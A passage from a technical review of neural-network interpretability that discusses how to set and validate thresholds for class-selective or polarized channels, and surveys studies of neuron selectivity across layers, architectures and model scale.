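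The usual solution is to run the same search on data in which any link between responses and classes is accidental:

1. Leave the channels' responses as they are and shuffle the labels among the images, so that each class keeps its size.
2. Count again how many images of each class turn the channel on, rank the classes, find the best group and record its score.
3. Repeat this many times with new shuffles.
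4. Set the threshold at a score that only a small share of the shuffles exceed.

The shuffled runs have to repeat every selection step in the real run. If a researcher finds the best group with the true labels and then shuffles the labels while keeping that group fixed, only the real score benefits from the search. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) follows this principle in a different kind of search, using the same shortlist sizes, search budget, thresholds and stopping rule in the shuffled runs as in the real one.

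The number of shuffles limits how strong the evidence can be. *CANNs* (2026), which describes a toolkit for studying models of brain circuits, notes that the smallest possible p-value with S shuffles is 1/(S + 1). For 512 channels, each with its own search, the corrected significance level is 0.05/512, or 1/10,240, so at least 10,239 shuffles are necessary. Recording only the highest score among all 512 channels in each shuffle takes less computation. Using the 95th percentile of these maxima as the threshold controls the risk of a false positive across the whole layer, and a thousand shuffles are enough to estimate it.

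For polarization, this shortcut can set the threshold too high for rarely active channels. Random channels that are on for half the images reach a two-sided score of about 0.37, while those that are on for a tenth stay near 0.10. The half-on channels would therefore set the threshold for all channels, and a rarely active channel could score far above its own chance level and still fail. Comparing each channel with its own shuffled scores before taking the maximum avoids this problem.

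*One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026) addresses a similar difficulty by calculating a separate threshold for each layer. It trains small classifiers on a network's internal responses to predict which parts of a protein line a binding pocket, and how well these classifiers can fit noise varies with depth. The paper shuffles labels only within each protein, so every protein keeps its own share of pocket sites. If dog photographs came mostly from one website and cup photographs from another, the equivalent would be to shuffle labels within each source collection. The paper also checks its thresholds by testing each shuffled run against a threshold built from the remaining runs. The share of shuffled runs that exceed their thresholds directly measures the false-alarm rate.

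*On the Behavior of Convolutional Nets for Feature Extraction* (2017), an early example of a low threshold, examined 12,416 image features from all the layers of a VGG network on eleven datasets. It scores each feature with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the feature's responses to one class and to all other images. The sign shows whether the class draws higher or lower responses. For an on/off channel, this score equals informedness.

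With shuffled labels, the highest feature score for most classes fell between 0.1 and 0.3. The researchers set the positive threshold at the score where the average number of features per class with real labels exceeded the number with shuffled labels by the most. This threshold ranged from 0.072 for a dataset of food pictures to 0.185 for one of birds. The number of images per class explained most of the variation (R² = 0.82), since small classes produce larger gaps by chance. By the paper's count, about 7,300 of the 12,416 features still passed the positive or the negative threshold for an average class. The thresholds therefore count more than half the network as relevant to a typical class, including features with scores far too low to call polarized.

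Maximising the difference in counts also doesn't limit false alarms. Suppose 4,000 real and 700 shuffled features pass one threshold, while 3,000 real and 10 shuffled features pass another. The first has the larger difference (3,300 versus 2,990), but the second has far fewer false alarms. Fixing the share of shuffled scores that may pass is safer.

Passing a shuffled-label test shows that the search alone would be unlikely to produce the score. It does not show that the individual channel is special, because a random mixture of channels might score equally well. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses a separate control for each question in language models. One replaces the direction under study with a random direction that has the statistics of typical responses, and the other refits the direction to shuffled labels. The shuffled labels were the stricter control in that work. For channels,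 random mixtures could be the stricter control, since images of the same class resemble each other and even a random mixture will separate some classes a little.

### Untrained networks

An untrained network with random weights can serve as a control that, unlike shuffled labels, preserves the visual differences between classes. A random filter might respond to large areas of blue, for example, and so distinguish boats from cups without any training. A threshold above the untrained scores therefore excludes selectivity that comes from the pictures and the architecture alone.

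Comparing a trained network with an untrained one can keep us from mistakenly crediting selectivity to training. *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) tested for neurons selective for the number of items in a picture. In a network trained to recognise objects, 9.6% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer passed the test, compared with 12.8% in the same network with random weights. The share depended on the number of test images, and when the sample was too small, untrained networks showed response curves like those of number-selective neurons in monkeys.

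More recent results with a stricter cutoff are more reassuring. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for small groups of dimensions in language models that identify a feature of the input, and counts a feature as found if it scores at least 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. None of 175 features passed in randomly initialised versions of two models, but 11 (6%) passed in a third. These false-alarm rates are rough because the check used one random seed per model. The average untrained score was above chance in every model, at 0.60 to 0.68, because similar inputs stay somewhat similar after passing through random weights.

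A difference from an untrained network doesn't prove that a channel is polarized, because training changes how often the channel is on, and the Jaccard index depends on that. The comparison also discounts any selectivity found in an untrained network, although a random channel that happened to separate boats from cups perfectly would be polarized under any definition based only on responses.

### Checking a cutoff against an outside standard

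The remaining option is to choose the threshold whose results agree best with an independent judgement, such as human ratings or a hierarchy of word meanings. Hesse and colleagues ran this kind of check on their test for polysemantic channels. Polysemanticity is a different property from polarization, but their test requires the same sort of decisions. They studied the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and in their supplement they describe all three cutoffs as "handpicked".

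Two of the cutoffs decide whether a channel is relevant to a class. The channel must supply more than 3% of the layer's total contribution to the class's output in more than 75% of the class's training images. The layer has 2,048 channels, so 3% is about 60 times an equal share. The 3% cutoff applies to each image, like an activation cutoff, and the 75% cutoff applies to the share of the class's images, much like the requirement that a polarized channel be on for nearly all of a class's images. A channel relevant to at least two classes becomes a candidate.

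The last cutoff applies to the cosine similarity between two classes' lists of contributions from the previous layer. Hesse and colleagues count a channel as polysemantic for the two classes if this similarity is below 0.5. For channel 1660, which responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers, the similarity was 0.47.

A check of the 0.5 cutoff compared this similarity with the distance between the two labels in WordNet, for all pairs of classes that shared a relevant channel. Two breeds of dog are close together in WordNet, and a clock and a cauliflower are far apart. Almost all the pairs below 0.5 had distant labels, so with this cutoff a shared concept, such as "dog", is seldom misclassified as two unrelated ones.

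This evidence is useful, but it supports only one side of the cutoff because it doesn't show how many polysemantic channels lie above 0.5. Most pairs of ImageNet classes are far apart in WordNet anyway, so the agreement is probably weaker evidence than it seems. As Hesse and colleagues say, WordNet is a proxy for similarity of meaning, which is itself a proxy for visual similarity. Dogs and rugs would count as unrelated, even though both activate fur detector E.

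Their splitting of polysemantic channels provides a second check. Each half loses the incoming connections that matter mainly for the other class. A connection matters mainly for one class if its relevance to that class, multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1, still exceeds its relevance to the other. An automatic procedure picks the factor that best separates the two halves on training images. Both halves keep the connections that belong to neither class alone. To avoid counting these twice, a third channel carries only them and enters the next step with a weight of −1. If the original channel received 5 from clock connections, 4 from cauliflower connections and 1 from shared ones, the halves would receive 6 and 5 and the third channel 1, so the total would still be 6 + 5 − 1 = 10.

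On new images, the third channel's response was close to zero. Images generated to activate channel 1660 as strongly as possible contained both clock parts and cauliflower patterns. Images generated for each of its two halves looked purer, though those for the clock half still contained faint traces of cauliflower, perhaps because the halves share many connections.

Hesse and colleagues split no channels above 0.5, so the splitting can't show that 0.5 is the right threshold. A cutoff of 0.45 would have excluded their best-known example.

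### How far the labels move

A researcher who cannot justify an exact threshold can at least show how much the results depend on it. Three papers from 2026 did this for language models, with findings that range from reassuring to rather alarming.

In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sorted the 168 units of GPT-2 Small (144 attention heads and 24 weight matrices) by the tasks they serve, labelling each unit as universal, shared by a family of related tasks, specific to one task, or mixed. They moved each of the five sorting thresholds up and down by 20%. For four of the thresholds, this relabelled at most three units. But lowering the threshold for "universal" from 0.20 to 0.16 relabelled 36 units (21%), and raising it to 0.24 relabelled 16.

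The universal group changes more than one would expect from those percentages. The procedure tests for "universal" first, so lowering that threshold can only add units to the group and raising it can only remove them. The group had 30 units at the default, so it would have 66 at 0.16 and 14 at 0.24. Zhang and colleagues argue that their main claim concerns the task families, which change fairly little under these thresholds. That seems fair, but any statement about how many units are universal would be of little use.

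A threshold can also be stable only because it is redundant, so stability is not always a good sign. One of the four stable thresholds had no effect at any value near its default, because another condition had already excluded every unit it could have affected.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, varied how many neurons they selected. They estimated how much each neuron contributes to each of 46 tasks in four domains (language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning), kept the top 0.1% for each task, and calculated the Jaccard index between the selected sets for every pair of tasks. The results below, for four cutoffs, are averages over six models.

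| Neurons kept per task | Overlap within a domain | Overlap across domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 |

The direction of the result is the same at every cutoff, but its size varies so much that a reader would infer four nearly separate systems from the first row alone and a mostly shared system from the last row alone.

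Han and colleagues attribute the decline to weaker, less specialised neurons that enter as the sets grow, and add that some of it is mathematically inevitable because larger sets overlap more. The inevitable part looks small, because two unrelated sets that each contain 5% of the neurons would have a Jaccard index of about 2.6%, and subtracting that from both overlaps raises the ratio only from 1.4 to 1.5. Most of the decline therefore seems to come from real sharing among the weaker neurons.

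The p-value was below 0.0001 in all four rows. Han and colleagues shuffled the domain labels 10,000 times, so the lowest p-value they could have obtained was 1/10,001, and the test could not distinguish a ratio of 5.4 from one of 1.4.

In *DPN-LE*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that respond differently when a model plays a character high or low in a personality trait. They measured the difference with Cohen's d, which is the same as d′. In one layer of LLaMA-3-8B, 59.9% of the 14,336 neurons had an absolute d above 0.5 for openness, 40.5% were above 0.8, and 30.4% were above 1.0. Doubling the cutoff from 0.5 to 1.0 roughly halved the number of neurons selected, and there was no natural cutoff in between.

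With 1,000 responses in each group, a d of 0.5 is about eleven standard errors from zero, so sampling noise has little to do with this result. These neurons do respond differently in the two conditions, but the difference is small. Psychologists usually call a d of 0.8 a large effect, yet if both groups of responses follow bell curves of equal width, the best possible dividing line puts only about 66% of each group on the correct side. Getting 95% of each group right would take a d of about 3.3, so even the strictest of these thresholds falls far short of polarization.

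In addition to a cutoff for d, Zheng and colleagues required a neuron to be in the top 0.5% by the raw difference between its two mean responses, which left about 70 neurons per layer. Even for the noisiest traits, requiring d to be above 0.8 removed fewer than 4% of these neurons, so the selection depended almost entirely on the raw difference. For a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, they lowered the cutoff for d to 0.3, explaining that its responses differed less between conditions. However, in the one layer of each model for which they give counts, Qwen had the larger share of neurons above 0.8 (40% against 29%, averaged over five traits). Using different cutoffs for different models may be reasonable for steering a model's behaviour, but it makes the numbers of selected neurons hard to compare.

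### What a paper should report

A count of polarized channels means little without both the response cutoff and the score cutoff. Either can change the count, and they interact, as when channel C's score fell from 1 to 0.2 under a top-10% rule. Researchers should also report how they reduced each response map to one number, because the response cutoff applies to that number.

The paper should also say what the researcher shuffled or randomised to produce the null, how many times, whether each run repeated the search over class groups, and how many channels would pass by chance. "Forty of 512 channels passed, against an average of two with shuffled labels" is much more informative than "p < 0.001". If the paper claims that training produced the polarization, an untrained network is worth adding as a comparison.

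The full distribution of scores shows whether there is a natural boundary. If most channels score below 0.3, a few score above 0.9 and hardly any fall in between, the exact threshold within that gap barely matters. Zhang and colleagues chose another of their thresholds this way. They measured how consistently the training signal for each of GPT-2's weights keeps its sign, found a distribution with two peaks, and set the threshold at 0.70, in the valley between them. If the scores form a single smooth peak, no threshold separates two kinds of channel, and describing the distribution would be less misleading than counting the channels above a threshold.

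A sweep then gives the count at a range of values for both cutoffs, ideally as a grid. For the five invented channels with the activation cutoff at zero, any polarization threshold from 0.71 to 1 selects C and D, but raising it from 0.66 to 0.69 drops A. The researcher should choose the main threshold before seeing the results, or choose it on one half of the images and report the count on the other half. Otherwise, the researcher must also repeat the threshold search when computing the null.

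## What selectivity measures show about layers, architectures and scale

Most research on how selectivity varies between layers, architectures and model sizes uses class averages or proxies that need no class labels. Very little uses set overlap. The reported trends may therefore not hold for how well channels match classes, let alone for polarization.

### Label clusters in convolutional filters

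Ido Kanter's physics group at Bar-Ilan University in Israel characterises a channel by what it contributes to the network's outputs. In *The mechanism underlying successful deep learning*, Tzach, Meir and colleagues (2023) applied this method to VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

1. Freeze the trained network up to some layer, connect that layer directly to ten new output units, one per class, and train only the new connections.
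2. Set all the new connections to zero except those from a single filter.
3. Show the network 1,000 test images of each class and add up the input that reaches each output unit. The result is a table with a row for each class of image and a column for each output.
4. Divide the table by its largest entry and mark the entries above 0.3.
5. Reorder the classes so that the marked entries form square blocks along the diagonal, as far as possible. Each block is a cluster of labels, and marked entries outside the blocks count as noise.

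In the last convolutional layer, repeated pooling has shrunk each map to one position, so a filter returns one number per image. Each entry in the table is then the filter's total response to a class multiplied by its weight to an output. Suppose a filter's average response is 2.0 to cats, 1.8 to dogs, 1.5 to horses and 0.1 to everything else, and its weights are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 to the three matching outputs and negative to the others. The largest entry, for cats and the cat output, is 2.0 per image. The entry for horses and the dog output is 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, or 0.68 after dividing by the largest. After this division, all nine entries for cats, dogs and horses are at least 0.6, and no other entry exceeds 0.05. The filter therefore has one cluster of three labels and no noise.

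This arithmetic also explains why, when Tzach and colleagues used a single filter from this layer to predict the class, it predicted the same label for every image. The imaginary filter would always predict "cat", because the cat output has the largest weight. It still carries information, because it sends much more input to the outputs for an image of a cat, dog or horse than for an image of a truck.

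Each of the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer had a single cluster, usually of three labels (2.88 on average), with 1.5 noise entries. Each label appeared in about 150 filters, an average that follows from the cluster size (512 × 3/10 ≈ 154). The more informative result is that this number varies little between labels, so no class depends on a handful of filters.

Tzach and colleagues explain the network's accuracy by adding up these weak signals. When the image shows a cat, about 150 filters contribute to the cat output. Each also contributes to two other labels, but these are spread across the nine wrong labels, so each wrong label gets contributions from only about 33 filters (150 × 2/9). The correct label therefore gets contributions from roughly five times as many filters as each wrong one, although no single filter identifies cats. This fits the absence of fully selective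 units in AlexNet, and it is what neuroscientists would call a population account of recognition.

In VGG-16, noise fell with depth, from about 20 entries per filter in the second layer to 1.5 in the thirteenth, the last convolutional layer. In the same layer of VGG-6, a shallower version, filters had 3.1 noise entries, and in a variant with different pooling they had 1.1. The networks with less noise were more accurate, as the account predicts: VGG-6 had 92% accuracy, VGG-16 had 94%, and the variant had 95.5%. However, three networks are too few to establish a relationship.

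The number of clusters also fell, from usually several per filter in the tenth layer to one in the thirteenth. Part of this change probably isn't due to learning. If a filter returns one non-negative number, each entry in its table is the product of a response and a weight. Suppose the cat–cat and truck–truck entries both exceed 0.3. The cat–truck and truck–cat entries have the same product as those two, so at least one cross entry must also exceed 0.3. Without noise, a filter in the thirteenth layer therefore can't have two separate clusters. The restriction is looser in the tenth layer, where a map still has four positions, each with its own weights.

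These clusters use class labels, but are based on averages, not on the overlap of sets. A cluster resembles the "on" group of a polarized channel. For example, with suitable weights, channel C would have a clean cluster of five animals. But a clean cluster is not evidence that a filter is polarized. Because step 4 divides out the overall strength, a filter that was on for only half of the cats, dogs and horses would have the same cluster as one that was on for all of them.

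### Units and attention heads in vision transformers

A vision transformer passes image patches through a series of blocks. In each block, several attention heads, which are groups of units, collect information from other patches, and a small fully connected network then processes the result. In *Unified CNNs and transformers underlying learning mechanism reveals multi-head attention modus vivendi*, Koresh, Gross and colleagues (2025) applied the cluster method to a compact transformer with seven blocks, each with four heads and 256 output units. They trained it on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, so each unit's table has 10,000 entries.

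In the last block, units averaged 4.9 clusters, with 2.9 labels in each, and 417 noise entries. Koresh and colleagues combine these figures into a signal-to-noise ratio for the whole block. The signal is the average number of times a label appears in the clusters of the 256 units, which was 37.4. The noise is the sum of 0.7 from other labels in the same clusters and 10.6 from the entries outside the clusters, which are averaged over the table. The ratio rose from 1.7 in the first block to about 3.3 in the last, increasing in every block but one.

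Koresh and colleagues conclude that units in transformers and filters in convolutional networks work in the same way, each narrowing the possible labels to a small cluster. This seems plausible for a whole layer, because noise spread thinly over many labels largely averages out. But it leaves out a lot about a single unit, since five clusters of three labels contain only about 45 entries, and roughly nine times as many marked entries lie outside the clusters.

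The results held for marking cutoffs between 0.2 and 0.4. At much higher cutoffs, the ratio no longer rose steadily with depth, and some labels almost disappeared from the clusters.

Units in the same head also tended to favour the same labels. Koresh and colleagues assigned a label to a head if it appeared in that head's clusters at least twice as often as in those of any other head. In the last block, 74 of the 100 labels could be assigned, with 23, 15, 15 and 21 going to the four heads. In the block before it, only 39 could. Labels were partly grouped by meaning. CIFAR-100 arranges its labels in 20 groups of five, such as five kinds of flower, and the head with 23 labels had two complete groups. A random set of 25 labels would contain 0.015 complete groups on average. Nothing in the architecture distinguishes the heads before training, so the researchers call this spontaneous symmetry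 breaking, a term from physics.

In *Low-latency vision transformers via large-scale multi-head attention*, Gross, Halevi and colleagues (2025) scored each head as a whole by silencing everything except its 64 units. The clusters were now close to single labels, with their average size falling from 1.39 in the first block to 1.03 in the last. Noise fell from 235 entries to 12.5. They contrast this with convolutional filters, whose clusters can exceed 15 labels when the dataset has enough classes. They argue that a convolutional layer compensates for less selective filters by having hundreds of them, while a transformer needs only a few heads because each one separates its labels cleanly.

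Each head in the last block had about 36 single-label clusters, so it separately picked out over a third of all the labels rather than being selective for just one. The contrast with filters also arises partly because the researchers scored more numbers together for a head. A head returns 64 numbers, while a late filter may return only one, which cannot produce 36 separate clusters. Gross and colleagues trained versions of the network with smaller heads in the last block, and Koresh and colleagues scored single units at what appears to be the same point in the network.

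| Units scored together | Clusters | Labels per cluster | Noise entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.52 | 137 |
| 8 | 11.8 | 1.30 | 139 |
| 16 | 15.4 | 1.17 | 55 |
| 32 | 30.5 | 1.06 | 11 |
| 64 | 36.5 | 1.03 | 12.5 |

Accuracy was about 81% for every head size, so the large heads' cleaner clusters did not improve it. A fairer comparison would score convolutional filters in groups of 64, although Gross and colleagues point out that filters have no natural grouping.

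### Neurons that recur across models

Dravid and colleagues studied much larger networks and, without starting from labels, looked for "Rosetta Neurons", a term from earlier work for neurons whose responses recur in separately trained models. The idea is that a neuron that recurs across models probably reflects something in the data rather than an accident of one training run.

To match two models, the researchers gave both the same inputs and recorded every neuron's response at every position. Language models can split the same text into different pieces, so the researchers compared responses over stretches of text between boundaries that both models share. For vision models, they resized the response maps to a common grid. They then calculated the correlation between every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other. Two neurons match if each is the other's most correlated neuron.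 There is no minimum correlation, so a match can be weak.

The language comparisons used about 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and models with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters from four families: Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5. The vision comparisons paired an image generator with an image recogniser and used 50,000 generated pictures. To check whether generated pictures could have distorted the result, the researchers matched two recognisers on real and on generated pictures. The generated pictures yielded 93% as many matches as the real ones, and the two sets of matched neurons overlapped, with a Jaccard index of about 0.8.

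The number of matches followed a power law, c × N^α, where N is the number of neurons and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7 in both language and vision. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matches, so the share of neurons that match falls to about 40% of its previous value. Each fit explained about 99% of the variation, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because several of the curves have only three points.

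The most controlled comparison used pairs of Pythia models of the same size that differed only in random seed. Models of every size were trained on the same amount of text.

| Neurons per model | Matches before training | Matches after training | Matched share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 51 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 6,144 | 101 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 12,288 | 143 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 36,864 | 97 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
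| 98,304 | 106 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

The exponent here was 0.68. Before training, the number of matches had no clear relationship with size, either here or in the main language and vision comparisons. In a second control, the researchers shuffled the positions in one of the trained models, so that they were correlating responses to different inputs, and only 20 to 100 matches remained. The matching procedure alone therefore doesn't produce the power law. Allowing a match when each neuron is among the other's few nearest neurons, instead of its single nearest, gave more matches but similar exponents.

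DINOv3, a vision model, was an exception because its matches did not rise steadily with size. Its training includes an extra constraint that keeps intermediate responses similar to those from earlier in training. Dravid and colleagues suspect that this constraint changes how features are distributed over neurons. If so, the power law depends on the training objective as well as size.

### The capacity model

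Dravid and colleagues explain the power law with a model of superposition in which features compete for a limited number of neurons. The feature ranked r in importance has importance proportional to r^−β, with β greater than 1. Its isolation s_r is the ratio of the variance it causes in its best neuron to the variance from everything else in that neuron. An isolation of 3 means that the feature accounts for three quarters of the neuron's variance.

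The network then distributes isolation so as to maximise

Σ w_r log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN,

where w_r is the importance and κ is a constant. The logarithm expresses diminishing returns: cleaning up a muddled feature helps a lot, and purifying a clean one helps little. The limit grows in proportion to N because each neuron has only so much variance to share out.

At the best allocation, a little more isolation must be equally valuable for every feature that has any, so w_r / (1 + s_r) is the same for all of them. This gives

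s_r = (r₀ / r)^β − 1

up to a cutoff rank r₀, and zero beyond it. Adding up the isolation shows that the total is roughly proportional to r₀^β. Since the total must also be proportional to N, r₀ grows as N^(1/β).

Suppose β is 2 and the cutoff rank is 100. The tenth feature then has an isolation of 99 and the fiftieth an isolation of 3. With four times as many neurons, the cutoff rank doubles to 200, and isolation rises to 399 for the tenth feature, 15 for the fiftieth and 3 for the hundredth. If two networks each isolate a feature to degree s, the model predicts a correlation of s / (1 + s) between their neurons, or 0.75 for an isolation of 3. If a match requires a correlation of at least 0.75, quadrupling the number of neurons doubles the number of matches from 50 to 100.

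The model also predicts that features that were already well isolated become even more isolated, while the average isolation of all the others falls towards zero because their number grows faster than their total isolation. Dravid and colleagues call this growing gap the Neuron Polarization Effect.

The model explains the shape of the law better than its numerical values. The exponent is 1/β, so exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 imply a β between about 1.4 and 2, but the researchers have no independent estimate of β. In simulations, matching recovered the predicted exponents, but the researchers had built the predicted isolation into the simulated neurons. The simulations therefore show that the matching procedure works, but they don't show that real networks allocate capacity this way.

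### Evidence for the Neuron Polarization Effect

To test the prediction, Dravid and colleagues used three proxies for selectivity in very large models without a fixed set of classes.

In language models, a neuron's output weights determine which tokens it makes more or less likely. One selectivity measure compares these weights with every token in the vocabulary and calculates the excess kurtosis of the similarities. Excess kurtosis is about zero for a bell curve and high when a few values are far from the rest, so a high value suggests that the neuron affects a small set of tokens. The average excess kurtosis rose with model size for the matched neurons and stayed near zero for the others.

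For vision models, GPT-5.4 received the 20 images that most activated a neuron, with maps of where the neuron responded, and judged whether a single visual feature explained them. The share of "yes" answers rose with model size for matched neurons and fell for the others. As a check on its judgments, GPT-5.4 also predicted which of ten new images would activate a neuron. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

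The remaining proxy, the excess kurtosis of a neuron's responses before the nonlinearity, works for both kinds of model. It rose with model size for matched neurons and stayed flat or fell slightly for the rest.

Some gap between the two groups is to be expected, because a neuron that mixes features in a way peculiar to one model is hard to match. The gap also widens, but this could partly be a selection effect. Suppose selectivity followed the same bell curve in every model and matching simply picked the most selective neurons. In the Pythia comparison, the matched share fell from 17% to 5%, so the matched group's average would rise from 1.5 standard deviations above the mean to about 2.0 in the larger model, even if nothing else had changed. The average of the remaining neurons would also rise a little, from −0.3 to −0.1. In the vision models it fell, so selection is unlikely to be the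 whole explanation there. Selection alone is harder to rule out for the language models, where the other neurons stayed near zero.

The Neuron Polarization Effect is a divergence between two populations of neurons, so it doesn't imply that any single channel is polarized. The kurtosis proxy can even be lower for a perfectly selective channel than for an unselective one. A channel that is on for a share p of its inputs and off for the rest has an excess kurtosis of 1/(p(1 − p)) − 6. This is −2, the lowest possible value, for channel C, which separates animals from everything else without error. It is 45 for channel B, which misses 80% of the dogs, and would also be 45 for a channel that was on for a random 2% of images.

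### Matched neurons and kinds of text

In one of two further experiments that used labels, Dravid and colleagues took the 20 passages that most activated each matched neuron and noted what kind of document each came from. As Pythia models grew, code and mathematics became increasingly overrepresented relative to their share of the text, while general prose and conversation declined. Randomly chosen unmatched neurons showed no such shift. The capacity model predicts a similar shift if the rarer patterns in specialised text are less important features that become clean enough to match only in larger models.

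The paper's other experiment is the only one that scores a neuron by its overlap with a class. The researchers picked one matched neuron in Pythia-6.9B whose strongest responses were to JavaScript passages, and used it to find JavaScript in a separate collection of functions written in six programming languages. They ranked the functions by the neuron's mean response and selected from the top until they had as much code as the collection contains in JavaScript. The Dice coefficient between the selected functions and the actual JavaScript functions was 0.98, which corresponds to a Jaccard index of 0.96. An unmatched neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09, and a random selection scored 0.06.

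A score of 0.98 is extremely high for a single neuron, but it was helped by a cutoff based on the true size of the class, which someone searching for an unknown class wouldn't know. The neuron was also the strongest candidate among those with JavaScript labels, although the researchers chose it before the test, using different text. The result shows how selective a matched neuron can be but provides little evidence about the typical one.

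### Specialisation without labels in simple networks

In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) studied why training produces selective units, using networks with one hidden layer and artificial data whose structure they knew. In one experiment, the inputs had 60 coordinates and fell into 25 clusters. For each cluster, one coordinate marked membership and another determined the number to be predicted. The network received no cluster labels.

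Each neuron gets two scores. The specialisation score compares the neuron's incoming weights with the two coordinates that matter for a cluster. It is 1 if all the weight is on those two, and a neuron counts as specialised if it scores at least 0.9. The monosemanticity score is the neuron's mean squared response to its own cluster divided by the sum of its mean squared responses to all the clusters. For an on/off neuron and clusters of equal size, this equals precision.

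The researchers tried four activation functions, ReLU, GELU (a smooth variant of ReLU), ReGLU and SwiGLU. In ReGLU and SwiGLU, each neuron passes one weighted sum through a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second weighted sum. The table leaves out neurons that contributed almost nothing to the output.

| Activation function | Active neurons | Specialised | Specialised neurons with a monosemanticity score above ½ | Active neurons meeting both criteria |
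|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 16% | 66% | 10% |
| GELU | 431 | 78% | 46% | 36% |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44% | 96% | 42% |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 58% | 72% | 41% |

Neurons with random weight directions essentially never reached 0.9 on specialisation, so specialisation is real. It doesn't guarantee selective responses, though, because more than half of the specialised GELU neurons drew most of their response from other clusters. For comparison, a neuron that responded equally to all the clusters would have a monosemanticity score of 0.04. The percentages also depend on how many neurons a network uses. ReLU has the lowest percentage in the last column but the largest number, about 400.

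Abedsoltan and colleagues also proved that specialisation arises in a simplified case, where a ReLU network starts from very small weights and has unlimited data. Early in training, each neuron moves almost independently towards weights that make its response correlate with the target. The only stable directions involve a single cluster, so from almost any starting point a neuron ends up with one random cluster. Covering all K clusters with probability 1 − η therefore takes about K ln(K/η) neurons, or about 155 for 25 clusters and 95% probability. The theorem covers only the weights, not whether a neuron stays off for other clusters.

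The artificial clusters serve as classes here, but the scores measure weights and average responses rather than set overlap. The clusters are also much better separated than photographs of dogs and cats are, which probably makes specialisation easier.

### Selective neurons from layer-by-layer training

The Forward-Forward Algorithm, on which Polar-FFA is also based, trains each layer on its own goodness score, whereas standard training adjusts all the layers together using the error at the output. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, adapted the algorithm to produce selective neurons. They trained a three-layer network on CLIP's representations of images and gave each broad category its own group of neurons, which processed only images from that category. They used ten categories for one dataset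 and about 300 for ImageNet. Training aimed to make the goodness score high for a pair of images from the same category and low for a pair from different categories.

Each neuron was scored using the 20 images that activated it most strongly. GPT-5.4-mini described each image, then proposed a sentence that captured what the images had in common. Two language models judged whether the sentence fitted each description. The average share that fitted was 0.829 according to one judge and 0.824 according to the other, and the judges agreed on 91% of the images.

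These averages describe the most coherent neurons, not typical ones, because the researchers chose the 430 neurons for having top images that resembled one another in CLIP's representation. (The paper's stated selection rule, the top 20 neurons per layer, would yield 120 for two three-layer networks, and the paper does not explain the difference.) The score is also a form of precision with a label fitted afterwards, so it has the same bias as the descriptions that Zhou and colleagues collected from paid workers. Tang and colleagues report no score for CLIP's own neurons under the same selection, so it is unclear how much the training rule contributed.

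They also found that neurons became more abstract with depth. A neuron in the first layer responded to eggnog, one in the second to things that fasten or link, such as chains, knots and padlocks, and one in the third to scenes with water in the background. They supported this order with examples and did not measure it. Training used class labels, through the broad categories, but did not specify which layer should be more abstract.

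### Selective units and unused freedom in the weights

*Flat oceans* (Lanzillotta and Hofmann, 2026) uses "selective" in a weaker sense. It studies directions in which a network's weights can move a considerable distance without changing the network's outputs on a given dataset, and it calls a ReLU unit selective if the unit is off for some of the inputs, whatever their classes.

If a unit is off for some images, its incoming weights have extra freedom, because the unit stays off for those images after a modest change to the weights. Such a change has no effect if it also preserves the unit's input sum for the images that turn it on. For example, a unit with 128 inputs and a bias has 129 adjustable numbers. If the inputs it receives from the images that turn it on span only 90 independent directions, modest changes in the other 39 directions have no effect.

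Lanzillotta and Hofmann counted these directions in small networks trained on handwritten digits, with three hidden layers of 128 units. They calculated all the free directions in a layer, then set aside those that exist because some inputs never vary or because the result doesn't affect later layers. Selective units accounted for at least 99.8% of the remainder in the second hidden layer and 92.7% in the third.

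Free directions of all kinds made up a larger share of the second layer's parameters in wider networks and a smaller share in deeper ones. At the end of training, the share was 6.7% with 32 units per layer and 87.9% with 256. With 128 units per layer, it fell from 79.9% with two hidden layers to zero with five.

A unit that was off for a random half of the 10,000 images would contribute almost nothing to these counts, since the 5,000 images it was on for would still vary in nearly every direction. The units that do contribute must be on for images that resemble one another in the previous layer, or for very few images. They could be selective for particular digits, but the counts would be the same if they responded to slanted strokes in all ten digits.

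## Whether selective channels matter to the network's output

A selectivity score depends only on a channel's responses and the images' labels, not on the weights that connect the channel to later layers. A high score therefore shows that the channel's activity is associated with a class, but not that the network uses that activity. If every outgoing weight of channel A were zero, A would still have a Jaccard index of 0.67 with the dogs, but removing it would not change the network's predictions.

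Researchers have two ways to test whether a network uses its selective channels. In ablation, they disable a channel in a trained network and measure what gets worse. They can also add a training penalty that makes the network become more or less selective than it otherwise would. The results can differ, because a trained network may rely on a selective channel that it could have done without if it had learned differently.

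### Disabling channels one at a time

In 2018, Morcos and colleagues ablated units in three networks: a fully connected one trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional one trained on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one trained on ImageNet. For every image, they set a unit's response, or a channel's whole map, to zero and recorded how much this raised the loss (the error measure that training minimises) on test images.

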